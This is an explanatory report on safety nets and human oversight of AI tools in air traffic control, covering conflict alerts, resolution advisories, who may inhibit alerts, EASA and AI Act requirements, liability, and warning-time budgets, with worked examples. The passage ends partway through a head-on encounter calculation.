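# Safety nets for AI in air traffic control: alerts, time to override, and the controller's option to ignore automated outputs

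## How controllers, alerts and AI tools work together

Air traffic control exists to prevent collisions, both between aircraft in the air and between aircraft and obstructions on an airport, and to keep traffic flowing in good order. Each controller is responsible for a sector, which is a defined block of airspace, or for an airport's runways and taxiways, and gives instructions to the pilots there, mostly by radio. For decades, software has supported controllers by assembling the radar picture and raising an alert when two aircraft come too close. Newer systems also recommend routes, altitudes or departure times, and some include machine-learned components. An AI tool of this kind will sometimes be wrong, and the controller then needs enough time and information to ignore or replace its output. How much time and information the controller has depends a good deal on where in the work the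 tool is used.

### Two aircraft in one sector

Suppose an airliner is cruising at 35,000 feet and another, climbing after departure, will cross its path in a few minutes. The controller's display shows each aircraft as a labelled symbol, using data from radar and the aircraft's transponders (radio units that reply with identity and altitude). The controller has to keep the two aircraft at least a separation minimum apart, either horizontally or vertically. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines separation minima in its global operational concept as the smallest displacements that keep the risk of collision at an acceptable level. The horizontal minimum varies with the airspace and the quality of surveillance. In airspace with reduced vertical separation, the vertical minimum is 1,000 feet between approved aircraft and 2,000 feet otherwise.

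The controller decides to stop the climb at 34,000 feet and transmits that clearance, and the crew reads it back. The controller checks the readback against the instruction, then watches the altitude on the label to see whether the aircraft levels off. ICAO divides this work into four steps, which the controller repeats continually: detect the conflict, work out a solution, carry it out, and monitor the result. EUROCONTROL (2017), the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, draws the sequence after an alert as two loosely coupled loops, one on the ground and one in the cockpit, with delays in both. The flight path doesn't change until the crew has heard and accepted the instruction and then sets the autopilot or flies the change by hand.

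In *Conflict Management* (2003), the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) objects to treating separation as a kind of medium-term collision avoidance. It considers a turn that resolves one conflict unacceptable if it takes the aircraft into a live firing area or disrupts the flow of arrivals for everyone else. An AI tool that resolves conflicts between pairs of aircraft well could therefore still give poor advice for a whole sector.

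Any step in the sequence can fail. The crew may mishear the clearance and climb to 35,000 feet, or the controller may never have noticed the crossing. EUROCONTROL attributes such failures partly to human attention, because people perceive selectively and tend to look for information that supports a decision they have already made. A controller who believes the climb stops at 34,000 feet has little reason to look at that label again soon.

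### Layers of protection, and who acts in each

ICAO's concept has three layers of defence against collision, the earliest of which it calls strategic conflict management. In this layer, airspace designers lay out routes, and traffic managers match the number of flights to the capacity of sectors and airports, mostly before departure. A later take-off or a different route would have prevented the crossing in the example. Planning cannot prevent every conflict, because weather, missed approaches and late changes keep disrupting the plan.

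Separation provision handles the conflicts that planning does not resolve, and in the example it is the controller's job. ICAO allows a pilot to be the separator in some cases, but requires that everyone know beforehand who has that role.

When separation has broken down, the pilots act to avoid a collision. The collision avoidance system on board, TCAS, detects other aircraft by their transponders and issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". The crew follows it at once, and a controller who hears of it must not try to change that aircraft's path.

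Conflict alert, the ground system's warning that two aircraft are or soon will be too close, fits awkwardly into this scheme. It goes to the controller, and it can go off while the pair still has its full separation. EUROCONTROL's policy describes it as contributing to both separation and collision avoidance, whereas *Consolidated baseline framework for Safety & Performance evaluation of STCA*, from the European air traffic research programme SESAR, treats collision avoidance as one service that ground and airborne systems support together. According to *Safety Nets* (2017), a EUROCONTROL guide, ground systems give up to two minutes of warning and airborne ones up to about 40 seconds, but after a sudden manoeuvre both may alert at about the same time, or the airborne system may alert first.

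The layers are useful only if one can fail without causing the next to fail. ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003) concludes that a collision avoidance system must not depend on the components that provide separation. It also excludes collision avoidance from the calculation of how safe separation has to be. Similarly, EUROCONTROL tells providers to disregard the presence of conflict alert when they calculate how much traffic a sector can handle. ICAO's reasoning applies to any kind of component, including AI tools, although its Secretariat did not have them in mind in 2003. A provider therefore could not justify using an unreliable AI tool for separation on the grounds that an alert was there as a backup.

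### Ground safety nets and controller tools

A safety net is a last-resort function that warns of imminent danger after normal control has failed to prevent it. Five kinds on the ground matter most:

- Conflict alert, in Europe Short Term Conflict Alert or STCA, warns that two aircraft are, or soon will be, closer than the separation minimum.
- Minimum safe altitude warning draws attention to an aircraft too close to terrain or an obstacle.
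- Area proximity warning covers flights that have entered, or are about to enter, airspace they have no permission to use.
- An approach path monitor alerts the controller when an aircraft on final approach leaves the safe path to the runway.
- A runway incursion alert warns of an aircraft or vehicle on a runway where it endangers another.

Most alerts in service are rule-based and use no machine learning. EUROCONTROL describes conflict alert as a set of rules with parameters that engineers adjust for each volume of airspace. SKYbrary's *Approach Path Monitor* (2026) explains that an approach path monitor uses surveillance data, the destination in the flight plan and user-defined limits. When such an alert goes wrong, an engineer can usually look for the threshold or input responsible. A learned model has no comparable list of thresholds to check. Experience with today's alerts is therefore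 a fair guide to how controllers react to warnings from any software, but a much weaker guide to how an AI tool will fail.

Unwanted alerts can be false alerts or nuisance alerts. A false alert appears even though its alerting conditions were not met, for instance because a radar reflection was displayed as an aircraft. A nuisance alert meets its conditions in a situation that needs no action, such as two aircraft converging in altitude when both will level off safely. Better data may prevent false alerts, but reducing nuisance alerts requires different rules or more information about what the aircraft intend to do.

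Controllers distinguish safety nets from controller tools. IFATCA's *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2025) takes its definitions from the federation's professional manual. A controller tool is any function that supplies information to help with planning and carrying out the work, without dictating a course of action. A safety net's sole purpose is to alert a pilot or controller to an imminent situation such as a collision. Every safety net is therefore a controller tool, but "not all controller tools qualify as safety nets".

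IFATCA worries that providers blur the line between controller tools and safety nets. At one European unit, the conflict alert activates two minutes before aircraft are projected to come closer than the minimum separation, which is still some way short of a collision. The federation considers an alert that predicts lost separation rather than an imminent collision to be a controller tool, even if it is called a safety net. Such early alerts are more often a nuisance, and people then want to switch them off. Two IFATCA member states in the Americas use two distinct stages. Their controllers can suppress an early advisory once they have begun to correct the situation, but if the correction is not enough, a second alert appears that nobody can suppress until separation is restored.

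Read strictly, IFATCA's definition of a safety net would exclude most conflict alerts, because EUROCONTROL defines short-term conflict alert (STCA) by a "potential or actual infringement of separation minima". IFATCA nevertheless lists STCA among the safety nets. For EUROCONTROL, a safety net is meant only to increase safety and doesn't change how the controller works, while a decision support tool is also meant to improve capacity or efficiency and may change how the controller works. This distinction suits AI tools better, because software that proposes a climb or a new sequence of arrivals changes the controller's work, whatever its supplier calls it. A controller who has come to plan around such software will have to work differently when it is unavailable.

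### An AI tool can warn, recommend or act

Some AI tools only warn. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* describes a camera-based system on trial at Heathrow that flags possible conflicts on the airfield and leaves the decision to the controller. The controller can easily ignore a mistaken flag, but a missing flag is harder to deal with because there is no output to question. Shem Malmquist, a pilot and instructor interviewed by the magazine, fears that people who depend on automation become less vigilant. A controller who has stopped scanning the runway because the cameras do it has no way to notice when the system fails without warning.

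Other tools produce advisories, which recommend an action that a person can accept or decline. One example is the traffic-management software that the US Federal Aviation Administration launched in September 2026. It works in the planning layer, and WBOI's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that controllers remain in charge of keeping aircraft apart. A poor recommendation at that stage might overload a sector or delay flights, but a controller could still prevent a loss of separation. The same error in a tool that proposes altitudes to the controller would affect aircraft much more directly.

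A tool acts when it carries out its choice itself, for example by sending a clearance to the cockpit over a data link. The boundary between recommending and acting is gradual. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) sets out a ten-step scale of automation. At the fifth step, the computer executes a suggestion if the human approves. At the sixth, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before executing it, and at the seventh, it executes first and informs the human afterwards. The difference between the fifth and sixth steps is large for a busy controller, who can stop an action at the fifth step by ignoring the suggestion but must veto it in time at the sixth.

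The Council wants a lower level of automation for riskier actions, such as issuing a clearance. The pilot may be unable to comply with the clearance or may follow it incorrectly, whereas handing an aircraft over to the next controller has predictable consequences.

In 2003 IFATCA said it was a mistake to believe that controllers can resume responsibility for separation at any moment after someone else has held it. If aircraft have been flying closer together than the controller's display can resolve, the controller may not even be able to tell their relative positions. IFATCA was referring to pilots temporarily taking responsibility for separation, but an AI tool that ran traffic more tightly than a human could manage would create the same problem. If the tool were withdrawn, the simpler system or manual procedure that replaced it would first have to spread the aircraft out.

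### Two meanings of "a safety net for AI"

A safety net for AI can mean an alert about the traffic. In the example of the climbing airliner, an AI tool might advise a climb straight through to 36,000 feet because it wrongly predicts that the other aircraft will already have passed, and the controller might accept the advice. Conflict alert calculates from the tracks of the two aircraft, so it can catch the danger whether the bad plan came from a person or from software, without anyone having to diagnose the AI tool first.

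This protection has gaps. It responds to danger, so an AI tool could repeatedly give inefficient advice without triggering an alert. It also comes late, when the aircraft are already converging. And it may share inputs with the tool it backs up. Conflict alert needs surveillance data, and EUROCONTROL recommends that it also use the altitude controllers have cleared each flight to, to make alerts more relevant. If an AI tool relied on the same faulty track, or entered a wrong cleared altitude into the shared system, the alert could be wrong too.

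"Alert" can also mean a warning about the AI tool itself. A performance monitor issues these warnings by checking whether an automated system is still working within its limits. It might report that a weather feed has stopped, or that aircraft have been climbing more slowly than the tool predicts. Conventional systems already have a basic version of this. EUROCONTROL requires a status message at controllers' and supervisors' positions whenever conflict alert is unavailable. Such a message indicates a degraded mode, in which a function is lost, reduced or unreliable, but it does not reveal when a tool is running normally and giving bad answers. The National Research Council lists two features that come closer to revealing this, integrity checks that compare one sensor source with another and confidence estimates for the system's own information.

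A health alert can come before any aircraft is in danger, which gives the controller time to stop using the tool in an orderly way. But it may not trigger when a tool operating within all its limits makes an error about one pair of aircraft, so an AI tool in the separation layer needs both kinds of alert.

### Disregard, override and inhibit

Disregarding an output means leaving it unused without changing the system. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), the chief executive of the company that builds the new American software says a traffic manager can decline a reroute it proposes, and he describes the human as the one who decides. This is the supplier's account of the design, and it does not establish how often managers will decline reroutes under pressure.

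Overriding means replacing an automated output or action with one's own. If a tool has already sent an instruction to climb to 36,000 feet, the controller must tell the crew to stop at 34,000, hear the readback and see the aircraft level off. Override time is the time the controller has to notice that an output is wrong, choose another action and have it take effect. Warning time is the interval between an alert and the predicted hazardous event. If the alert is the controller's first sign of trouble, the controller must notice it and choose an action, and the aircraft must respond, all within the warning time.

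Inhibiting alerts means suppressing them for an area, a flight or a whole function. IFATCA describes a European unit where a supervisor, at a controller's request, can turn off alerts for a single aircraft on a photographic survey or a parachute drop, because its manoeuvres would otherwise trigger them repeatedly. This turns off every type of alert for that callsign, including warnings of real conflicts.

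## What the rules let a controller ignore, override or switch off

A controller may decline an altitude that an AI tool recommends, but must look into a conflict alert at once and must not instruct a pilot to fly against a resolution advisory. A supervisor or an engineer usually decides whether to switch off a whole function.

Most of the rules behind these differences concern conventional software. ICAO publishes worldwide procedures for controllers in PANS-ATM (Doc 4444), and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes American ones in Order JO 7110.65. EUROCONTROL adapts ICAO's wording in its guidelines for conflict alert. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller's choices for AI recommendations in a worked example. The paper presents a general framework for human oversight and tries it out on air traffic control, among other fields.

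| Output | May the controller leave it unused? | What the controller must do | Who can switch it off, and who must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommendation | Yes | Decide on a clearance | In the worked example, controllers and supervisors can disable a malfunctioning tool |
| Conflict alert | Only after assessing it | Assess it without delay and act if separation requires it | Local instructions say when someone may inhibit it for an area or a flight; all controllers concerned must know |
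| Resolution advisory in the cockpit | The pilot follows it, whatever the controller thinks of it | Leave the aircraft's path alone once the pilot reports the manoeuvre | The equipment is on board and outside the controller's authority |
| A whole function, such as conflict alert for a control centre | Does not apply | Work with the fallback | Usually engineers, often with a supervisor's approval; controllers and supervisors must see that it is unavailable |

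### Alerts and resolution advisories

When a conflict alert concerns a controlled flight, EUROCONTROL says that the controller "shall without delay assess the situation" and, if necessary, act to keep or restore the separation minimum. The controller may therefore judge that no action is needed. If the climbing airliner in the earlier example sets off an alert while it is already levelling at 34,000 feet, a controller who checks the label, sees the climb slowing and does nothing has complied with the rule.

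The FAA's order imposes the same duty in nearly the same words. Under the order, a controller who enters the keystroke to suppress an alert also acknowledges the alert and confirms that appropriate action has been or will be taken.

EUROCONTROL's guidelines are advisory, and a provider has to meet the numbered requirements only if it wants to claim compliance. But the requirements on procedures come from ICAO's manual.

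The duty to assess an alert doesn't depend on how the software calculates it, so the duty would still apply if machine learning replaced fixed rules, but it could become harder to meet. EUROCONTROL observes that whatever kept a controller from noticing a danger may also keep them from recognising the reason for the alert. With a rule-based alert, the reason is normally visible in the positions and speeds of two aircraft. A learned alert might respond to a pattern that the display doesn't show, and the controller would then have to assess the alert without knowing what triggered it.

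The controller has no such discretion over resolution advisories. Once the pilot has reported the manoeuvre, ICAO bans the controller from changing the aircraft's path, and the FAA's order forbids instructions contrary to what the crew has reported. Until then, the controller may issue instructions without knowing about the advisory, as happened before the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen. An AI tool that sent clearances by data link would need the same information and the same prohibition. Otherwise it could send a clearance that conflicts with the crew's manoeuvre while the controller was correctly staying silent.

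### Who may switch off an alert

EUROCONTROL wants conflict alert to include a way to inhibit alerts in predefined areas, such as military exercise areas, and for individual flights, such as those in formation. Aircraft in these cases fly close together on purpose. Local instructions should state the conditions for inhibiting alerts and the procedures that apply while they are off. The FAA's order allows controllers to inhibit conflict alerts only for aircraft that routinely operate where standard separation doesn't apply. It also requires them to coordinate before suppressing or inhibiting an alert for another position.

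Practice varies among the examples IFATCA collected from its member associations in 2023. At one European unit, controllers can suppress only a medium-term alert. Engineers can switch off the short-term alert, and controllers then slow the rate of flights. At another unit, controllers can mute a conflict alert, but only managers and technicians can access the function itself. In one approach control unit, all the safety nets are off. The conflict alert works in the area control centre, but technicians cannot adjust it for the approach unit's different separation minima, so it became a nuisance in the approach unit.

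Some controllers work around systems that give them no proper way to suppress alerts. IFATCA reports that in the Middle East the only way to turn off a low-altitude alert is to relabel the aircraft as a visual flight. This puts a false entry into the system, and any AI tool that reads the flight category would receive it too. A South American provider used a single sound, like a ringing telephone, for every kind of safety alert, and turned it off because it rang all day.

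In its 2025 working paper, IFATCA proposed a much stricter policy. Controllers could silence only the sound of a safety net alert, and only at their own position. The sound would return after a short time if the danger persisted, and the visual alert would stay until the event was over. No controller, manager or technician could deactivate a safety net on the spur of the moment. It could still be shut down to install or change a system, or to deal with a degraded one, under procedures that controllers had helped to write. An inhibition left in place after the reason for it has gone can be fatal. Before the 1997 crash at Guam, for example, the FAA had inhibited the low-altitude warning over most of the area it was meant to cover.

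The IFATCA proposal is in tension with Gaube and colleagues' example, in which controllers and supervisors can disable any malfunctioning system. The two positions are compatible for separate products, because it makes sense for a recommendation tool to be easy to switch off and for a last-resort alert to be hard to switch off. A single AI product that both recommends climbs and warns of conflicts would need a separate switch for each function. Otherwise, a controller who switched off poor recommendations would also lose the warnings.

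### What Europe plans to require of AI tools

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, sorts AI systems by their relationship to the person using them. Level 0 systems gather and analyse information but don't interact directly with a user and aren't linked to a decision. Level 1 systems support a person's perception, analysis or decisions. Level 2 systems decide or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human involvement in real time.

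EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning splits each of the middle levels, 1 and 2, in two. Level 1A is augmentation and Level 1B is assistance with decisions. AINonline (2024) gives a cockpit example of each from the paper. A camera system that shows the pilot the aircraft's position relative to the runway is Level 1A. Voice recognition software that picks up a controller's radio call and suggests the frequency change to the crew is Level 1B. At Level 2A, cooperation, the system does its assigned part of a task towards the user's goal. At Level 2B, collaboration, the person and the system work on a shared goal and can adjust who does what.

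By analogy, a predicted flight path on a controller's display would be Level 1A and a recommended climb Level 1B. The recommended climb is easier to ignore because the controller can decline it, whereas a controller who has planned around a predicted path has already used it. The landing camera therefore supplies uncertainty and validity flags with its measurements, and a predicted flight path would need something similar. At Level 2, as at the sixth step of the National Research Council's scale, ignoring the system lets its action go ahead.

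EASA asks for "a clear and workable human role", with training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery worked out. It adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Users should also get an explanation, as detailed as the situation requires, of the system's purpose, assumptions and limits and the meaning of its outputs. EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. An applicant who relied on a "decline" button would have to show that a controller could still use it sensibly with a full sector and bad weather.

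EASA also requires more scrutiny of a tool the more people rely on its output. A tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces, but an organisation that relies on unverified output in a safety-related activity should have the tool qualified. Being free to ignore a recommendation does not count as verifying it. A controller who accepts thirty recommended altitudes in an hour, after a glance at each, has relied on most of them without full verification.

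These expectations are not yet binding on control centres. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, is based on the 2024 concept paper and lists the regulations EASA means to amend, including those on air traffic service providers, ground equipment and controllers' licences. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, which would respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal in 2026 would apply the general framework to each field of aviation. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, comments closed in February.

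The second proposal matters more to controllers because it is meant to adapt the rules for air traffic management. In its paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA lists the first proposal among its recent work but reports no outcome of the consultation and no second proposal. EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. If no user is present, nobody can disregard a bad output in time, so protection has to come from limits and fallbacks that the designers build in.

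### How far the AI Act reaches

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people assigned to oversee them, as appropriate and proportionate, decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Those people must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. They must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it.

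Article 14 applies to air traffic control only indirectly. Article 108, as adopted in 2024, amends the EU's basic aviation law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, to require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes detailed aviation rules on AI used as a safety component. EASA expected this arrangement from the draft Act in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), which named air traffic management among the fields it would affect. A controller's legal power to override an AI tool will therefore come from the aviation rules that EASA is still preparing. The rule-makers have some freedom to adapt Article 14 to a control room, because they only have to take its requirements into account.

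They will probably need that freedom for the stop button. Gaube and colleagues point out that traffic has to be scheduled while it is flying and that "aircraft cannot be parked or paused". Because the aircraft keep flying after the software is stopped, the safe state that the Act asks for would have to include a controller with an up-to-date picture of the traffic, and few enough aircraft to handle by the fallback method.

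### Authority to intervene and the means to do it

In Gaube and colleagues' example, a controller who receives a recommended climb to 36,000 feet has six options. The controller can accept it, override it by clearing the aircraft to 34,000 feet instead, modify it (perhaps by delaying the climb), or verify it with a pilot, a supervisor or ground staff. If the risk is serious, the controller can temporarily disable the function and revert to manual procedures, or escalate the problem to technical support or log it for later evaluation.

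These options differ greatly in the effort they take and the disruption they cause. Overriding one climb takes a radio call, whereas verification takes time from the controller and somebody else. Disabling the function may affect neighbouring sectors that were planning with the same predictions. The appendix is also unclear about who may disable it. It gives both controllers and supervisors the authority to disable malfunctioning systems, but later suggests that supervisors may decide when to activate and deactivate them. The appendix lists two risks to oversight, which are workload and unclear responsibility between controller and supervisor.

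The framework's main text warns that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm but without the agency to do it. The air traffic control appendix, a template filled in to show how the framework works, describes infeasible oversight as "almost unheard of" in the field but cites no incident counts or control-room observations to support this. Its example of infeasible oversight is a control system that has become unusable, for which many organisations have a basic backup with just enough functions to land everyone. Everybody in the room would notice that breakdown. The main text's warning fits a much less obvious situation, in which the system is running normally, one recommendation is wrong, and the controller has forty seconds and three other calls waiting.

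Controllers working with conventional alerts already sometimes have responsibilities they lack adequate means to meet. EUROCONTROL accepts that warning time may be insufficient after a sudden, unexpected manoeuvre, but the controller still has a duty to act. The approach controllers whose safety nets are off are still responsible for separation. IFATCA's policy is that controllers should not be liable for incidents caused by inaccurate data whose integrity they could not check, which suggests that its members regard this as a real possibility. These examples don't show how common the problem is, but they make "almost unheard of" hard to accept as a description of individual decisions, even if total loss of oversight is rare.

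An AI tool could widen the gap between controllers' authority and their means of using it well. The appendix lists as a benefit that controllers no longer need to rely on simulating flight paths in their heads. But according to the main text, which cites research on other kinds of work, reduced practice erodes the expertise that oversight requires. Controllers who have stopped making their own predictions would still have all six options, but a much weaker basis for choosing among them.

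### Whether a safety case may count on safety nets

Before a provider introduces a new tool, it usually has to produce a safety case, a documented argument that the operation will be acceptably safe. People have long disagreed about whether a safety case may count the protection from an alert that catches the tool's mistakes. In the early 2000s EUROCONTROL's Safety Regulation Commission held that air traffic management had to meet its target level of safety without counting safety nets.

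An example with invented numbers illustrates the practical difference. Suppose that failures of separation would cause one collision in 10 million flight hours if nothing else intervened, and that conflict alert prevents nine out of ten of those collisions. With credit for the alert, the expected rate is one collision in 100 million hours. If the target is one in 50 million, the operation meets it only if the alert is counted.

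Peter Brooker (2004), in *Why the Eurocontrol Safety Regulation Commission Policy on Safety Nets and Risk Assessment is Wrong*, argued that safety nets are an integral part of the system's defences, so a hazard analysis should include the deaths they prevent. He also thought the Commission's policy would hold back safety improvements. This is plausible because, under the policy, a provider that spends money on a better alert gets no credit for it in its safety case.

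The weak point in taking credit for the alert is the assumption that it works nine times out of ten. The calculation multiplies the collision rate by the chance that the alert fails *given that separation has already failed*, which may be far higher than the alert's ordinary failure rate. If a corrupted radar track misleads both the controller and the alert, that chance is close to one and the alert adds almost no protection. EUROCONTROL's guidelines say that nobody should expect conflict alert to catch every relevant situation with adequate warning, because its designers must balance detection against nuisance alerts.

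Published positions today still mostly agree with the Commission. EUROCONTROL's rule on sector capacity, for example, leaves out conflict alert. IFATCA's 2024 policy excluded conflict alert from safety cases unless a provider could demonstrate that controllers use it to assure separation. That exception has some logic, since an alert that controllers rely on every day is part of normal work and its failures matter accordingly. The 2025 working paper proposed dropping the exception and excluding every safety net from safety cases.

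An analysis can include alerts even if it can't take credit for them. EUROCONTROL has separate guidance on making a safety case for conflict alert, which covers the alert's own hazards. For an AI tool, Brooker's call for an integrated analysis is persuasive even if his view on credit is not, because only a study of the tool and the alert together would find the inputs they share. But past rescue rates come from traffic that people managed, and a tool that makes different mistakes could leave the alert with less time or a harder conflict geometry. Until a provider has evidence on that point, it has no sound number to replace the nine out of ten.

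### Who answers for an ignored alert or a bad recommendation

A controller who assesses an alert and decides not to act has met the duty to assess, though an investigator may still question the decision. It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a controller did this or failed the duty by never looking, because looking at a display leaves no trace. EUROCONTROL requires providers to make alert data available for later analysis, and notes that a complete analysis may also need surveillance data and voice recordings. These records show when the alert appeared and what the controller then said on the radio. Under the FAA's order, an entry suppressing the alert would be stronger evidence that the controller had noticed it.

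Responsibility is clearer for resolution advisories. Under ICAO's manual, once an aircraft departs from its clearance to follow one, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. The controller becomes responsible again after the crew reports that the aircraft has resumed its clearance or acknowledges a new one from the controller. IFATCA's policy is also that a controller should not be liable for a loss of separation due to a resolution advisory.

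No comparable rule covers a bad recommendation from an AI tool. If the controller accepts the climb to 36,000 feet, the controller issues the clearance as their own. IFATCA's older policy on conflict alert was that installing the system would not necessarily increase a controller's legal liability "unless STCA provides a definitive course of action". An AI recommendation fits that condition fairly well. The 2025 working paper proposed a broader statement, that fitting any controller tool or safety net should not increase liability. This might still not cover an AI tool that dictates a course of action, because IFATCA's definition of a controller tool excludes such systems. These are the positions of a professional federation, and national law decides who is liable.

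Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, expect the shift of authority towards AI systems to have considerable legal implications. This shift affects how responsibility is divided between developers and the organisations and people that use their products, but the paper does not propose a division. EASA asks applicants who remains responsible for a decision when automation is advanced. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA also looked to a proposed EU directive on AI liability, which the Commission withdrew in 2025.

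In the meantime, who gets blamed for a failure could depend heavily on the available evidence. Gaube and colleagues warn that blame sometimes shifts from designers and organisations to the individual overseer. Control centres already record what controllers do and say, including their conversations with pilots and supervisors. Gaube and colleagues suggest that AI tools should also record the wind estimates, aircraft performance and waypoint calculations behind each prediction. Without that record, an investigator can replay the controller's clearance but may never find out why the tool recommended it.

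## How much time an alert leaves, and what false alerts cost

The duty to assess an alert without delay is only useful if the alert comes early enough for the controller to act. With conventional conflict alert, engineers largely determine the warning time in advance, when they choose how far ahead the software predicts and how much evidence it needs before it alerts. Earlier alerts give the controller more time, but they rest on less certain predictions, so more of them turn out to be unneeded.

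### From radar track to alert

Conflict alert checks pairs of aircraft, and 200 aircraft make 19,900 possible pairs. The software first selects eligible flights, which must have a transponder that reports altitude. A provider may also require a match with a flight plan or a list of transponder codes. A coarse filter then removes pairs that are nowhere near a conflict. In the second part of its guidelines, EUROCONTROL (2017) advises engineers to check whether these two steps are discarding real conflicts if the alert performs badly, because later steps don't check discarded pairs.

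For each remaining pair, the software predicts both flight paths. The basic method, linear prediction, projects each aircraft forward at its current speed, direction and climb rate. If **r** and **v** are one aircraft's horizontal position and velocity relative to the other, the predicted horizontal distance after *t* seconds is |**r** + **v***t*|. An optional turning prediction, more useful around airports than in cruise, continues any turn already under way. The software searches its prediction horizon, the period it calculates ahead, for the first time when the horizontal and vertical distances are both below their thresholds. This is the predicted time of violation.

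Some systems check predicted positions only at fixed time steps, and they can miss a conflict if the steps are too long. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each are within 2.5 nautical miles of each other for only 20 seconds, so a system with a 2.5-mile threshold and steps longer than 20 seconds could miss the encounter.

One noisy radar return can produce a bad prediction, so the software usually checks for confirmation. It can count how many surveillance updates predict the same conflict and test how soon the violation is due. If updates arrive every five seconds, three in a row take ten seconds from first to last, so EUROCONTROL says that tests for imminent conflicts must not wait for the count to build up. It also rejects using a longer count to fix split tracks, where the system shows one aircraft as two and raises a false alert about the "pair". A longer count would also delay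 alerts about real conflicts, so engineers should write separate logic to detect split tracks.

Once a conflict passes these tests, the alert appears at least at the position of the controller working the aircraft, and it must remain as long as the alert conditions exist. A learned detector might predict flight paths better than these fixed rules, but it would also need a threshold for how much evidence to wait for, and waiting would likewise leave the controller less time to act.

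### What the controller sees and hears

An alert must attract the controller's attention and identify the aircraft involved. EUROCONTROL requires at least a visual alert. The first part of its guidelines makes sound optional, while the second recommends it.

Most displays flash the aircraft labels or change their colour, and some add a short text such as "STCA" to the label. A line joining the two symbols shows which aircraft the alert concerns. Other displays draw a vector to where each aircraft will be at the closest point, or list the details in a separate box, which helps when labels overlap illegibly. All of these take up space on the same screen, and when formation flights or split tracks set off many alerts at once, the joining lines become distracting.

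An audible alarm reaches a controller who is looking elsewhere, but a continuous one can be transmitted over the radio behind the controller's instructions and confuse pilots. An alarm that is too loud, too frequent or unpleasant becomes a nuisance. The guidelines recommend designing the sound for the particular room, taking into account its other noises and its usual number of alerts.

The display should also help the controller tell urgent alerts from less urgent ones. EUROCONTROL suggests showing either the time left to the conflict or two severity levels, high and low, which controllers can take in quickly. It considers the predicted miss distance a poor guide to urgency. Two aircraft that will pass a mile apart in 90 seconds need less immediate attention than two that will pass two miles apart in 20 seconds.

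Some systems let the controller quieten an alert by acknowledging it after giving an instruction that will solve the problem. A system that calculates severity, like the two-stage alerts in the Americas, may accept acknowledgement only for low-severity alerts. Acknowledgement affects only an alert that is already on the screen, unlike inhibition.

### The time budget

When the geometry permits, EUROCONTROL requires enough warning time for every step from the controller recognising the alert to the aircraft successfully completing a suitable manoeuvre. It gives no minimum in seconds. A provider can work one out by subtracting the delays from the prediction horizon:

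*override time left = prediction horizon − detection and confirmation − noticing − understanding − radio call and readback − pilot response and manoeuvre*

The result is how much time the controller has to spare when overriding. If it is negative, the aircraft will lose separation even if everyone reacts as expected.

The best source here for the human delays is *PASS Final report* (Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud, 2010), which summarises a EUROCONTROL study of conflict alert and TCAS. The study covered 180 occurrences in which at least one of the two systems had gone off. Most came from French, Swiss and German control centres in 2007 and 2008, and the rest from public reports in five other countries. On average, controllers gave the first avoiding instruction about ten seconds after the conflict alert, and the aircraft began to manoeuvre about ten seconds after that. Pilots responded three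 seconds sooner when the controller used the standard urgent wording for avoiding action.

These averages combine several steps of the budget. The first ten seconds include noticing, understanding and choosing an instruction, and the second ten include the transmission and the pilot's reaction. The study gives no separate time for the readback or for completing the manoeuvre. Response times also varied widely. Controllers gave a few instructions before the alert and others well after it, and they did not react to about one alert in seven. Because the occurrences came from incident reports, the sample leans towards serious cases, and Aveneau and colleagues advise caution in applying the figures to normal operations.

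Observed warning times averaged 26 seconds before the loss of separation en route and 20 seconds in approach airspace. Subtracting the two average delays leaves six seconds en route and none in approach for the aircraft to turn or change altitude. This estimate is rough because the averages don't all cover the same occurrences, but it suggests that in a typical reported case the alert was more useful for limiting the loss of separation than for preventing it.

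### Two aircraft head-on

Suppose two airliners fly towards each other at the same altitude at 450 knots each. They close at 900 knots, or 0.25 nautical miles a second. The horizontal separation minimum is five nautical miles. A system with a prediction horizon of 120 seconds, the longest setting in the PASS study, detects the conflict that long before the separation falls below the minimum. The gap shrinks by 30 miles in that time, so the aircraft are 35 miles apart at detection.

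If we assume that surveillance updates are five seconds apart, three updates take ten seconds and the alert appears at 32.5 miles. With the average delays from the PASS study, the controller speaks at 30 miles and one aircraft begins to manoeuvre at 27.5 miles.

The distance the manoeuvre needs depends on the instruction. If one aircraft turns by an angle θ and the other flies straight on, geometry gives a closest distance of *D* × sin(θ/2), where *D* is the distance between them at the turn. For a turn of 30 degrees to preserve five miles, *D* must be at least 19.3 miles, which the pair reaches 57 seconds before the predicted loss of separation. An airliner can't change direction instantly, so rolling into the turn and coming round takes another 15 seconds (also assumed). The turn therefore uses 72 seconds of the available time, leaving 18.

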